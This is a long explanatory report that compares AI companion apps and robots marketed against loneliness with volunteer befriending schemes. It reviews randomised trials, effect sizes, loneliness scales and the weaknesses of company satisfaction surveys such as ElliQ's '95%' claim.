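# Outcomes and evidence standards for AI companions marketed against loneliness

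## Loneliness, befriending and AI companions

AI companions are chatbots, apps and robots that companies offer mainly as partners for conversation or a relationship. Many of these companies advertise their products as a remedy for loneliness, and some public agencies buy them for that purpose. Charities have used conversation against loneliness for much longer, through befriending schemes in which a volunteer regularly calls or visits one person. Researchers have tested these schemes in randomised trials since the early 1990s, so befriending is a natural comparison for AI companions, both for how much regular conversation helps and for how much evidence a provider should have before promising a benefit.

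### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distressing sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few or infrequent social contacts, whether or not one feels lonely. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing loneliness as a painful feeling and isolation as an objective lack of connections. An outsider can count a person's contacts but must rely on that person to report loneliness.

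Suppose a widower of 80 lives alone, speaks to his daughter on Sundays, and spends his time reading and gardening. He is isolated, but he isn't lonely if he wants no more company than he has. His granddaughter shares a flat with four other students and eats with them most evenings. She isn't isolated, but she is lonely because she feels that none of them knows her. A chatbot might ease her loneliness but leave her more isolated if she stopped eating with her flatmates. Her grandfather might enjoy using one too, but he would be as isolated as before. A study that measures only loneliness or only isolation can miss a change in the other.

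WHO estimates that about one in six people worldwide is lonely. Loneliness also affects young people, with 17–21% of those aged 13 to 29 reporting it. WHO has less data on social isolation, but estimates that it affects up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents.

### How a befriending service works

Befriending is regular one-to-one companionship from a volunteer, which an organisation arranges and monitors. Siette, Cassidy and Priebe (2017) trace formal befriending to a 1962 programme for people in suicidal crisis and report over 3,500 schemes in the UK. Their review of trials included only free services in which volunteers offered emotional companionship. It excluded help from paid workers, relatives, and people who had had the same illness as the person they were helping.

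Befriending services follow a fairly standard day-to-day procedure. Age UK Norfolk's *Befriending Manual* (2025) describes a telephone service for people aged 65 and over in one English county. An older person, a relative or a professional makes the referral. Staff then check that the person can hear and communicate clearly by phone, is not in treatment for mental illness and does not have a drug or alcohol problem. They also turn away people with advanced dementia whom a call might distress. Staff ring each new member to explain the service and look for a suitable volunteer. Demand is high and there is often a waiting list, so an assistant calls the person every fortnight until a volunteer is free.

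Volunteers supply references, pass a criminal-record check and go through an induction before their first call. Each takes on at most six members and normally rings each of them once a week. Under the manual, volunteers may not counsel, give medical advice, accept gifts or probe into subjects such as money. They log the date and length of every call and tell staff about any worrying change in the member. The staff team can bring in social services if abuse is suspected. For support, volunteers have group meetings three times a year, an annual review, and a talk with staff after a difficult call.

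A case closes when the member no longer wants the calls, moves into residential care, becomes too ill, or needs more than a volunteer can give. Staff write to explain the decision and may point the person to a doctor, a counsellor or another charity. The volunteer then has to end contact.

Face-to-face schemes add some steps at the start. Voluntary Support's *How does Befriending with Time to Talk work?* describes a service in Surrey where a manager first meets the person and carries out a risk assessment. The manager later introduces the volunteer in person, and everyone signs an agreement on boundaries and expectations.

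### AI companions, their users and their income

The products vary widely in form. Replika and Nomi are apps in which the user designs a character and talks to it by text or voice, as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, is a voice-activated robot for older people that starts conversations and reminds them about medication. Meela, a voice service from a New York company, comes closest to telephone befriending. Its software rings older people on their ordinary phones at scheduled times, brings up details from earlier calls and flags complaints such as leg pain to care staff. GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors* describes a similar service that sends family members a short update after each call.

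General assistants such as ChatGPT fall outside the definition because their makers offer them for every kind of task. People also use them for company, which is one reason estimates of "AI companion" use vary widely. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Its *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

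Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates of use. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of online US adults have significant social or emotional interactions with general assistants. A third of that group, or about 9% of online adults, regard the bot as a friend. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Counting messages instead of people gives a much smaller figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. These results are compatible because many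 people occasionally turn to a general assistant for company, while far fewer describe companionship as something they use it for.

Companion apps make most of their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases. A 2024 App Store listing for *Nomi* showed a standard plan at $19.99, or $119.99 for a year. Replika is free to start, and the paid version unlocks voice calls and a romantic relationship, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety also says the character's mood depends partly on how often the user talks to it and how many purchased gifts or coins the user gives it.

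Institutions often buy the products made for older people. Meela works with care homes, and Fortune (2023) reported that New York State's Office for the Aging planned to hand out 834 ElliQ robots. Who pays affects the provider's incentives. A subscription app earns more the longer a user stays, whereas a charity with a waiting list gains nothing by keeping someone who no longer needs the calls.

### Four kinds of claim

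Companies make several different promises about loneliness, often in the same paragraph. Four of them need separate evidence.

*Relief in the moment* means the user feels better during or soon after a conversation. Replika's listing in Meta's app store invites users to "calm anxiety" with a confidant who is "here for you 24/7".

*A lasting fall in loneliness* means that the user is less lonely weeks or months later, even when the product is switched off. Intuition Robotics makes this kind of claim, "ElliQ reduced loneliness by 95%", in *The benefits of an AI-driven social robot for area agencies on aging* (2024), a page for the public bodies that might buy the robot. Many marketing claims don't specify how long the effect lasts. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Replika's investors told the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main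 features, which could refer to relief lasting an evening or a year.

Companies usually suggest that their AI companions are as good as a person without saying so directly. An older App Store listing for Luka's Replika offered an AI "so good it almost seems human", and Nomi's makers advertised "human-level long term memory". In a promotional article, *Meela Delivers Companionship and AI-Powered Conversation to America’s Seniors*, Meela's lead investor, Bain Capital Ventures, said a Meela call feels like a "catch-up with a friend". Meela's own launch announcement is more modest, describing the service as a supplement to human interaction.

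*Being safe* is the vaguest of the four. Replika's Meta listing advertises a "safe, judgment-free space", which a reader could take as a promise about privacy, kindness, or the absence of harm. Replika's current App Store text also addresses the worry that companions replace people, saying "the right AI doesn't keep you in". This is a testable claim about how users spend their time.

### What a trial adds to a survey

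*The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reports that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". The figure comes from a questionnaire that asked users whether they felt less lonely with the robot, so it reflects their opinions of the product and not a comparison of loneliness before and after. The company sent the questionnaire to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, which excluded anyone who gave up on the robot within the first month. Of the 278, 173 completed it and about 166 gave the favourable answer, or 60% of those asked. The post calls the respondents a "randomized group", but all of them had the robot.

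The percentage of satisfied users also doesn't show how much loneliness fell. If 95% of users feel slightly less lonely, loneliness has not fallen by 95%. The 2024 sales page nonetheless describes a fall in loneliness "by 95%", which it attributes to New York State's programme, and *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) was still repeating the claim in February 2026.

Even a careful before-and-after measurement could overstate a companion's benefit, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway, as grief eases or a new town becomes familiar. Comparing users with non-users can leave cause and effect unclear. In the Gallup survey, the young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI or the AI had made them lonelier.

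A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the product and measure everyone in the same way. The participants who don't get it form a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the product. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial of 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the others went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier than the comparison group, which a satisfaction survey would have missed.

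Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results into a standardised effect (SMD, or Cohen's *d*):

*d* = (average of the product group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose the product group finishes at 42 points on a loneliness scale, the comparison group finishes at 44, and the standard deviation is 10. Dividing the 2-point difference by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect of 0.2 in the product's favour. Lower scores are better here, so reviewers often flip the sign to make a positive number mean a benefit. A gap of 0.3 points on a short scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also an effect of 0.2.

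Any single trial could have produced a slightly different result with other participants, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For the main patient-reported outcomes of seven befriending trials, Siette and colleagues calculated a combined effect of 0.18, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.36. With the 10-point standard deviation used above, the best estimate is 1.8 points and the interval runs from about zero to 3.6. The interval only just includes zero, and Siette and colleagues treat the benefit as real but small. Small trials give much wider intervals. With 50 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so a trial of that size could easily miss an effect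 as small as befriending's.

### Befriending as a benchmark

Befriending services are a reasonable comparison for AI companions, first because they share a purpose. Age UK Norfolk says its weekly call is meant to reduce loneliness and isolation, and Intuition Robotics describes ElliQ in nearly the same terms. The two also reach some of the same people. New York's Office for the Aging was already running friendly-visitor programmes and phone trees for isolated older residents when it added ElliQ. Finally, neither depends on clinical skill. Befrienders are barred from counselling, so any good the calls do has to come from regular, friendly attention. That makes befriending a fairer standard than psychotherapy for a companion app whose maker sells only company.

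However, befriending services and companion apps only partly share the same users. Befriending charities select the people they serve. Norfolk's exclusions would keep out many lonely people who are also ill, and Age UK Barnet, in London, warns that its service cannot cope with complex needs. Anyone over 18 can download Replika, including people a befriending coordinator would have referred to a doctor. Companion apps also attract young adults, while much befriending is for older people. The benchmark therefore fits Meela or ElliQ better than it fits Replika.

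The most obvious difference between befriending and AI companions is availability. A Norfolk member gets one call a week, between 9am and 7pm. ElliQ averages 50 interactions a day per user, according to its maker's figures in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). That is about as many in a day as a befriended person has calls in a year. Many of those interactions may be only medication reminders. Still, if contact itself is what helps, a companion has far more opportunity to help, and a result no better than befriending's would be disappointing. Its constant availability also gives it more opportunity to replace contact with other people.

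Befriending is normally free to the person who receives it, but it requires volunteers' time and paid staff, so places are limited. This complicates the choice of comparison for AI companions, because the realistic alternative for somebody on a waiting list is a fortnightly check-in call or nothing. A companion that helped less than a volunteer could still be worth having for people on the list, provided that its maker did not advertise it as equal to a volunteer.

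Descriptions of befriending differ on whether the relationship is mutual. Age UK Barnet wants members who can form a "mutually rewarding" relationship with a volunteer, and Age UK York's *Befriending Support* also aims to benefit both sides. Siette and colleagues, by contrast, define befriending as a one-way relationship, and Norfolk's volunteers reveal little about themselves. In every version, the member talks to a person who chose to ring and might enjoy the conversation. Software can imitate this. In a review on Replika's App Store listing, one user mentions that the character had spoken of its own boredom and loneliness. Trials are needed to show whether the imitation relieves loneliness as well as a human befriender does.

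Supervision is the difference with the clearest practical consequences. A befriender who hears something alarming can tell a coordinator, who can act on it. Meela has a similar system for care homes, which sends alerts to staff. Replika instead promises that conversations are "private and not shared with any third parties". Many users will want that privacy, but it also means that no outside coordinator is monitoring conversations for signs of danger. Befriending trials tested companionship with supervision in place, so their safety record does not show that a product without it is safe.

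## What human befriending programmes achieve

Taken together, randomised trials of befriending suggest that regular contact with a volunteer makes people feel slightly better, but they don't show that it makes people less lonely. One trial of frequent phone calls did find a clear fall in loneliness after four weeks. Studies that only compare people before and after a programme tend to report better results, partly because many lonely people improve without any help.

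### Reviews of befriending trials

Siette and colleagues screened more than 20,000 records and found 14 trials, published between 1991 and 2016. They rated seven at low risk of bias, which here meant that recruiters could not foresee which group the next person would join and that at least 80% of participants gave final data. The review's total of 2,411 participants is slightly too high because it includes the 248 people that researchers planned to recruit for PLINY, a telephone trial in one English city. Mountain, Hind and colleagues (2014), in *‘Putting Life in Years’ (PLINY) telephone friendship groups research study*, report results for a pilot group of 70.

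Participants in the 14 trials included people caring for a relative with dementia, people with schizophrenia or bowel cancer, and isolated older people. A typical programme offered an hour a week for about three months, and volunteers' training ranged from one hour to six days.

The overall benefit that Siette and colleagues found, a standardised effect of 0.18, comes from pooling each trial's main outcome, provided participants rated it themselves. These outcomes included depression and quality of life, but none of the 14 trials had loneliness as its main outcome. Five measured it as an additional outcome, with a combined effect of −0.03 (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.12). Negative numbers favour befriending here, so the best estimate is a benefit close to zero. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval runs from a 1.8-point improvement to a 1.2-point worsening.

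One explanation is that befriending doesn't relieve loneliness. Another is that the trials enrolled many people who had little loneliness to relieve. Siette and colleagues point out that participants often had no particular problem with the outcome under study when they joined. The PLINY trial, for example, was open to anyone aged 75 or over who lived independently and had good cognitive function, and its two groups started with average loneliness scores of only 3.3 and 4.0 on an 11-question scale. Six months later the difference between the groups was zero, with a confidence interval of one point either way. Because participants had little loneliness to reduce on average, this result is only weak evidence against befriending for lonely people.

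Mead, Lester and colleagues (2010) reached a more positive conclusion in an earlier review of depression, *Effects of befriending on depressive symptoms and distress*. They combined nine trials and found that befriending reduced depressive symptoms by 0.27 standard deviations in the short term (interval 0.06 to 0.48). In five trials that followed people for a year or more, the reduction was 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). Siette and colleagues also estimated a reduction of 0.18 in depression, but their interval ran from −0.05 to 0.41, so they reported no effect. The two reviews differ more in how certain the benefit is than in its estimated size.

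The two reviews also studied partly different things, and only four trials appear in both. Mead and colleagues included paid befrienders, and only half of their 24 studies used lay volunteers. The rest used nurses, therapists, students and others. A nurse's weekly visits may well help a new mother, but that isn't evidence that a volunteer scheme works. Mead and colleagues also saw signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the short-term figure too high. Six of the comparisons with usual care or no treatment measured social support, and the four with usable data gave a combined effect of 0.004.

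More recent reviews mostly group befriending with other programmes. *Effectiveness of home-based interventions in improving loneliness and social connectedness* (2023) combines 14 randomised trials of programmes that reach older people at home. It reports less loneliness, with favourable results whether volunteers or professionals delivered the programmes, but rates the evidence as low quality. *Tackling social disconnection* (Hansen, Nes and colleagues, 2024) examines 29 reviews of programmes against loneliness and isolation. The reviews that calculated an average effect found small to moderate benefits, while those that only described the trials found mixed effects or none. Social programmes, which include befriending, looked most promising against isolation, and psychological programmes looked most promising against loneliness.

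Hansen and colleagues also found that earlier overviews contradicted one another. One listed social support as effective and befriending as ineffective, although befriending is usually considered a form of social support. Because the categories are so inconsistent, individual trials are more informative than another pooled average.

### Frequent calls in Texas

The best evidence that calls can reduce loneliness comes from Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*. In the summer of 2020 they enrolled 240 clients of a Meals on Wheels charity in central Texas. The average age was 69, and just over half lived alone. Clients could join whether or not they felt lonely, unless they had a cognitive impairment or were in hospice care.

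Half of the participants received calls for four weeks from 16 callers aged 17 to 23, nearly all of them students. The callers had about two hours of preparation and a $200 stipend. They learned to let the other person choose the subject and to ask questions about it, without a script or any therapy techniques. Everyone in this group got five calls in the first week and then chose to receive two to five a week. Most chose five. The target was under ten minutes per call, though some ran longer. The other half heard nothing for four weeks and then received a $10 gift card.

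On the three-question UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 3 to 9, the average fell from 6.5 to 5.2 in the group receiving calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 in the comparison group. The final gap of 1.1 points (interval 0.5 to 1.7) is a standardised effect of 0.48, well above any of the averages in the Siette review. On the six-question De Jong Gierveld scale, the effect was only 0.17, which chance could explain, perhaps because that scale deals less with feelings. Depression and anxiety also improved. The share of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% among those who got calls and stayed at about 50% among those who did not.

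Participants felt less lonely after the calls but remained about as isolated as before. A questionnaire about contact with family and friends showed no significant difference between the groups, as Kahlon and colleagues had expected.

Thirteen people in the call group gave no final data, compared with one in the other group. Seven of the 13 had left after one or two calls. This imbalance could have made the programme look slightly more effective than it was. If all 13 had ended at the group's starting average of 6.5, the gap between the groups would have been about 1.0 points instead of 1.1.

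It is harder to know how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers took their last measurement when the calls ended, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit lasted through the following month. About two thirds of participants said the pandemic had changed their contact with other people, which may have made a daily phone call unusually welcome. The comparison group got no calls, so the trial also can't separate the effect of attentive listening from the effect of simply getting a call. Kahlon and colleagues note that a weekly check-in call had made no difference in earlier research.

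This is the closest human precedent for AI services that phone older people. The calls were short, frequent and easy to arrange, and the trial compared them with no calls. A product that achieved 0.48 in a similar trial would match the best result for befriending, which is much better than the average befriending result.

### Conversation compared with taught skills in Hong Kong

A much larger trial in Hong Kong, HEAL-HOA, compared befriending with two programmes that teach ways of coping. The researchers enrolled 1,151 people aged 65 or over who lived alone, had low incomes and had no internet at home. Unlike the Texas team, they took only people who scored as lonely (at least 6 on the three-question UCLA scale).

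Kwok, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation*, describe the programmes and their results after one and three months. Each group was to receive eight half-hour calls over four weeks from lonely volunteers aged 50 to 70. One group learned behavioural activation, in which the caller helps a person choose rewarding activities, plan them and get around obstacles. A second group learned mindfulness, which trains people to notice and accept what they are feeling. In the befriending group, callers taught nothing and chatted about the weather, television or the news. This group was the attention control, which means it received similar time and contact without the techniques being tested.

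In *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared befriending with taught programmes in behavioural activation and mindfulness. After four weeks, neither programme had a significant advantage over befriending on the full UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80. At three months, the behavioural activation group scored 2.0 points lower than the befriended group, and the mindfulness group 1.5 points lower. They report that both differences had shrunk to about 0.7 points by 12 months, a quarter of the 2.86 points they treat as the smallest meaningful change.

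So befriending did almost as well as the taught programmes in the long run. All three may have helped, or none may have made much difference. HEAL-HOA can't show which, because it had no group without calls. The befriended group's average fell from 51.5 at the start to 50.7 after four weeks. Two months after the calls stopped it was 50.9, no longer significantly below the starting point. In the 12-month analysis it was 48.8, but eight phone calls can hardly explain an improvement that came long after they ended. Hong Kong was lifting its Covid restrictions during the follow-up period, and people could see one another again.

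On the De Jong scale, befriended participants had lower loneliness scores than the mindfulness group at one and three months. But they had started about half a point lower on this scale, which only runs from 0 to 6, so the calls may not explain the difference.

The trial's biggest weakness is attrition. By 12 months, 699 of the 1,151 participants (60.7%) had dropped out. The dropout rate was lowest in the befriending group, at 49.7%, compared with 59.1% for behavioural activation and 70.4% for mindfulness. The pandemic caused part of this difference. Distancing rules delayed the training of mindfulness volunteers, and 130 participants assigned to those volunteers dropped out in that period. But participants were also more likely to keep up with the befriending calls. About 77% completed at least six of the eight, compared with 63% for behavioural activation and 48% for mindfulness, perhaps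 because chatting about television is easier to keep up than a programme of exercises.

Because so many people were missing, and more from some groups than others, a difference of 0.7 points could depend on who stayed. Tang and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of distortion, though such checks can only use the answers people gave. Among participants who followed their programme as planned, neither taught programme had a significant advantage over befriending.

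### More social contact in London

A trial in east London found nearly the reverse of the Texas result, as befriended patients had more contact with other people but felt no better. For *Effectiveness of a volunteer befriending programme for patients with schizophrenia*, Priebe, Chevalier and colleagues (2020) enrolled 124 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder who spent less than an hour a day on social or leisure activities. Half were to meet a volunteer every week for a year and do things together. The others had one conversation with a researcher about activities they might enjoy. Both groups received a booklet of local activities.

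Befriending made no clear difference to the main outcome, time spent on activities. After a year, the befriended group spent 9 minutes more a day on activities than the comparison group, with an interval from 41 minutes less to 59 minutes more. Symptoms, quality of life and self-esteem did not differ either. The researchers did not measure loneliness.

The befriended patients did see more people. At the start, patients had typically met one or two people over the previous four days. After a year, the befriended group had met about 0.5 more people than the comparison group, and six months after the programme ended the difference was 0.7. The share who had seen a friend in the past week rose from 31% to 49% in the befriended group and fell from 38% to 30% in the comparison group. Researchers timed the one-year interviews so that meetings with the volunteer would not count.

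This trial is the best evidence that a befriender can increase people's contact with others, and it bears directly on the worry that AI companions reduce it. The evidence is still fragile, because social contact was one of several secondary outcomes, and with enough outcomes one will often look positive by chance. The intervals also only just exclude zero, at 0.04 to 0.99 after a year and 0.05 to 1.40 six months later. However, the difference appeared on two measures and lasted beyond the programme. A later review of programmes for people with psychosis (Vinu and Georgiades, 2025, *Social Functioning Interventions in Psychosis*) rates the trial's quality as moderate.

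### Harms in the trials

The table compares the four trials. They differ most in whom they admitted and in what the comparison group received.

| Trial | Who could join | Comparison group | Length of programme | Last measurement | Attrition | Harms and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Kahlon and colleagues) | Meals on Wheels clients without cognitive impairment or hospice care | No calls | 4 weeks | End of programme | 13 of 120 with calls, 1 of 120 without | 34 alerts to staff, one person removed for safety |
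| HEAL-HOA (Kwok and colleagues; Tang and colleagues) | Lonely people aged 65 or over, living alone on low incomes, no home internet | Befriending, as the control for two taught programmes | 4 weeks | 12 months | 60.7% overall, 49.7% of the befriended | Two deaths in the mindfulness group, unrelated to the calls |
| PLINY (Mountain and colleagues) | People aged 75 or over, living independently, with good cognitive function | No programme | Up to 18 weeks | 6 months | 14 of 70 | No count given |
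| London (Priebe and colleagues) | Adults aged 18 to 65 with schizophrenia or a related disorder and little social activity | One conversation and a booklet | 12 months | 18 months | 26% at 12 months | No count given |

The Texas trial has the most useful safety record. Callers had a list of problems to report to the charity, including threats to a person's safety, lack of food and money trouble. They raised 34 alerts in four weeks, or roughly one for every 60 scheduled calls, based on an estimate of about 2,000 calls from the number participants asked for. The calls did not necessarily cause any of these problems, and several might have gone unnoticed without them. Loneliness scores don't capture this advantage of having a supervised caller.

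The trials also screened out people at higher risk. HEAL-HOA excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder or recent suicidal thoughts, and the London team excluded patients with a significant history of violence. The trials' safety records therefore don't cover everyone who might use a companion app. None of the four trials measured whether participants came to depend on their volunteer or felt worse when the contact ended, so there are no befriending figures on either risk to compare with those for an AI companion.

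### Why before-and-after results look better

Many befriending services can't run a trial, so they ask people how lonely they are at the start and again a few months later. Balta, Katsas and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Loneliness in Older Adults during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, did this for a Greek programme, Friendship at Every Age. People over 60 could ring its loneliness helpline, and at the end of the call the volunteer asked whether they would like a regular telephone friend. Those who agreed talked to the same volunteer at least once a week, usually for more than half an hour.

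Of 275 people who answered the first questionnaire, 168 answered again after three months. Their average score on the three-question UCLA scale fell by 0.85 points (interval 0.54 to 1.16), and the share who counted as not lonely rose from 15% to 28%. The fall is nearly as large as the 1.1-point difference in Texas, but the Greek figure includes the effects of everything else that changed over the three months, so the two figures measure different things.

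One such change is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. Since people tend to seek help when they feel worst, some improvement is likely even without calls. If the average in the wider population stays the same, the expected later score is

expected later score = population average + *r* × (first score − population average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two measurements. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to others, and lower if positions change. Suppose older people average 5 on the three-question scale and those who sign up for a befriender average 7. With the correlation of 0.6 that Kahlon and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, the expected later score is 5 + 0.6 × 2, or 6.2. The group would improve by 0.8 points without any programme, which is almost the whole Greek result.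 With a correlation of 0.8, it would improve by 0.4 points, about half the Greek result.

The first two averages are invented, so this doesn't prove that the Greek calls did nothing. But there is good reason to suspect a large effect of this kind. Participants joined straight after ringing a loneliness helpline, presumably at a bad moment. Balta and colleagues also found that the helpline received more calls when Covid cases were rising, which suggests that many participants would have signed up during the worst weeks of an outbreak.

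The London trial shows how misleading a before-and-after figure can be. Befriended patients went from 20 minutes of activity a day to 81, but patients who only had the conversation and the booklet went from 17 minutes to 70. Without that comparison group, a service could have claimed to have quadrupled its clients' activity. The entry rule probably contributed to both increases, because it admitted people who had been inactive over the past four days, including some who were just having a quiet week. Priebe and colleagues add that patients may have understated their activity at first, since reporting more than an hour a day would have excluded them.

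Dropout can inflate the result further. In Greece, 107 of the 275 people gave no second answer. If their loneliness had not changed, the average improvement for the whole group would have been about 0.5 points instead of 0.85. If they left because the calls weren't helping or because they had become more ill, the average could be lower still. But some may have left because they felt better and no longer wanted a befriender.

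Gratitude also affects the answers. Someone who has enjoyed three months of conversation with a kind volunteer may not want to tell the organisation they are as lonely as ever. In Greece, the programme's own coordinators did the first interviews. A neutral interviewer would only partly help, because participants would still know what they had received.

Randomisation removes most of these distortions. Both groups regress to the mean by the same amount on average, so the difference between them is unaffected. Gratitude can still bias the answers. In the Texas trial, the interviewer who asked about loneliness did not know who had received calls, but the participants did. People in a comparison group may also give gloomier answers because they had hoped for a befriender. Mountain and colleagues mention this possibility in PLINY, where one member of the comparison group withdrew because they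 were unhappy with their allocation. Giving the comparison group friendly attention too reduces the problem.

Hansen and colleagues cite several analyses in which before-and-after studies significantly overestimated benefits compared with randomised trials. A drop in loneliness among users of an AI companion has the same weaknesses, so comparing it with befriending's results from randomised trials would be unfair.

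Burn, Chevalier and colleagues interviewed 34 volunteers and 28 patients from the London trial for *Patient and befriender experiences of participating in a befriending programme* (2020). They invited everyone who had attended at least one session, which excluded patients who never met a volunteer. The befrienders were mostly students, according to *Psychosis befriending programmes are challenging but beneficial*, a summary by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

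Patients quoted by Priebe and colleagues describe feeling more confident and better understood. One valued a volunteer who found people with schizophrenia interesting and did not talk down to them. Others had worse experiences. One man was embarrassed that his befriender was younger than he was, and another patient said of a volunteer, "it felt like she didn't want to be here". Befriending is valuable partly because volunteers choose to come, but this also means that a person can feel unwanted.

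Priebe and colleagues question whether randomised trials are the right way to judge befriending. They argue that a trial measures gains at the end of the programme, whereas a year of good company may be worthwhile even if nothing has changed afterwards. But a trial could also measure enjoyment by asking people about it during the year. The argument is a fair defence of befriending as a pleasant part of someone's week, but it doesn't support a claim that befriending reduces loneliness. The same distinction would apply to an AI companion that people enjoy but that leaves them no less lonely.

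### Missed meetings and missing volunteers

Many people in befriending trials got much less befriending than the researchers intended. Adherence ranged from 32% to 100% in the ten trials in the Siette review that reported it. The lowest figure comes from a trial with people caring for a relative with dementia, where only 48% asked for the befriender on offer and 32% received the full six months. In a trial with chronically depressed women, 23% never met their befriender and another 19% met them only once. The trial with 100% adherence lasted six weeks, and its two student visitors rescheduled any cancelled visits.

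Low take-up makes a programme look weaker than it is for those who use it. Researchers normally compare everyone who was offered the programme with everyone who wasn't, because dropping the people who stayed away would undo the randomisation. If the offer alone has no effect, the benefit for users can be estimated as

effect among users = effect among everyone offered ÷ share who used it

If half the group took part, an overall effect of 0.18 would mean an effect of about 0.36 for those who did. The same correction would raise the effect on loneliness only from 0.03 to 0.06.

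In the London trial, 14 of the 63 patients assigned a befriender never met one, and about half had more than 12 meetings in the year. Priebe and colleagues estimated that befriending added 9 minutes of activity a day for patients who had met their volunteer at least 13 times. This estimate was almost identical to the one for the whole group and even less precise. Poor attendance therefore doesn't seem to have hidden a large benefit on the trial's main outcome.

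Befriending programmes sometimes have enough participants but too few volunteers. PLINY began as the pilot stage of a larger trial. Each participant was to receive up to six weekly calls from a volunteer, who would then lead hour-long group calls for 12 weeks. Mountain and colleagues informed 9,579 older people about the study, 298 enquired, and 70 joined in the first 95 days. That met the recruitment target, and the researchers kept enrolling people.

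The charity providing the service could not supply enough volunteers. Its contract was to recruit and train 50 in a year. Over five months, 42 people expressed interest, 12 started training, four began making calls and three went on to lead groups. Some of those who left had found work or gone back to full-time education. One grew tired of waiting for participants. By January 2013, 55 of the 78 people assigned to befriending had no volunteer to lead their group, and the funder ended the trial early.

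In the pilot, people assigned to befriending had better mental health, by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale after adjusting for age, sex and starting score. Mountain and colleagues warn against relying on this number. The groups were small, and only nine of the 26 people in the befriending group who gave final data had completed at least three quarters of the group calls.

Other projects have had more success with volunteers. Mountain and colleagues cite an earlier befriending trial in which 60 of 124 interested people completed training and 49 befriended someone. That trial could pay for dedicated coordinators and recruited through more than one type of organisation. In HEAL-HOA, 148 of the 185 people assigned to volunteer delivered their calls. The Texas team needed only 16 callers for 120 people, but it found them through mailing lists and personal contacts in the first summer of the pandemic.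 Kahlon and colleagues caution that these callers probably wanted to help this particular group, which could make the result harder to repeat with others.

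## Measuring loneliness and wellbeing, and how much change matters

The Texas calls reduced loneliness clearly on one questionnaire and only slightly on another, so whether they worked depends partly on which questionnaire is used. Researchers have several well-tested questionnaires but have not agreed on how much loneliness has to fall before the change matters to the person. Some studies of AI companions ask people how lonely they feel just before and after a chat, which can show relief in the moment but not a lasting change.

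### The main loneliness scales

*Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025), written for the UK government, reviewed 50 studies that tracked people's loneliness to evaluate a programme. The full UCLA scale was used in 21 studies, the De Jong Gierveld scale in 12 and the three-question UCLA scale in 11. The table compares these scales with two simpler measures.

| Measure | Range | Sample question or statement | What it can detect | Main weakness |
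|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UCLA scale (20 questions) | 20–80 | "How often do you feel part of a group of friends?" | Fairly small changes in usual loneliness | Long and repetitive |
| Short UCLA scale (3 questions) | 3–9 | "How often do you feel left out?" | Average differences between large groups | Only seven possible scores |
| De Jong Gierveld scale (6 statements) | 0–6 | "There are plenty of people I can rely on when I have problems" | Missing a close bond and missing a wider circle, separately | Can miss partial improvement |
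| Direct question | Varies | "How often do you feel lonely?" | Whether people describe themselves as lonely | Stigma discourages honest answers |
| Momentary rating | Varies | "How lonely do you feel right now?" | Relief within minutes | No information about the following days |

The full UCLA scale has eleven questions that describe loneliness and nine that describe its absence. Each answer scores 1 to 4 points, and researchers reverse the scores for the nine favourable questions so that a higher total means more loneliness. The scale has no clinical cut-off. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older people in Mexico City, lists proposed bands in which 35 to 49 is moderate loneliness and 50 to 64 is moderately high. The HEAL-HOA participants started at about 51.

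The short UCLA scale measures how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Someone who goes from "often" to "some of the time" on one question improves by one point, the smallest step the scale allows. Experts told Alma Economics that this can be a big improvement for the person. The 1.1-point difference in Texas is about one such step per participant.

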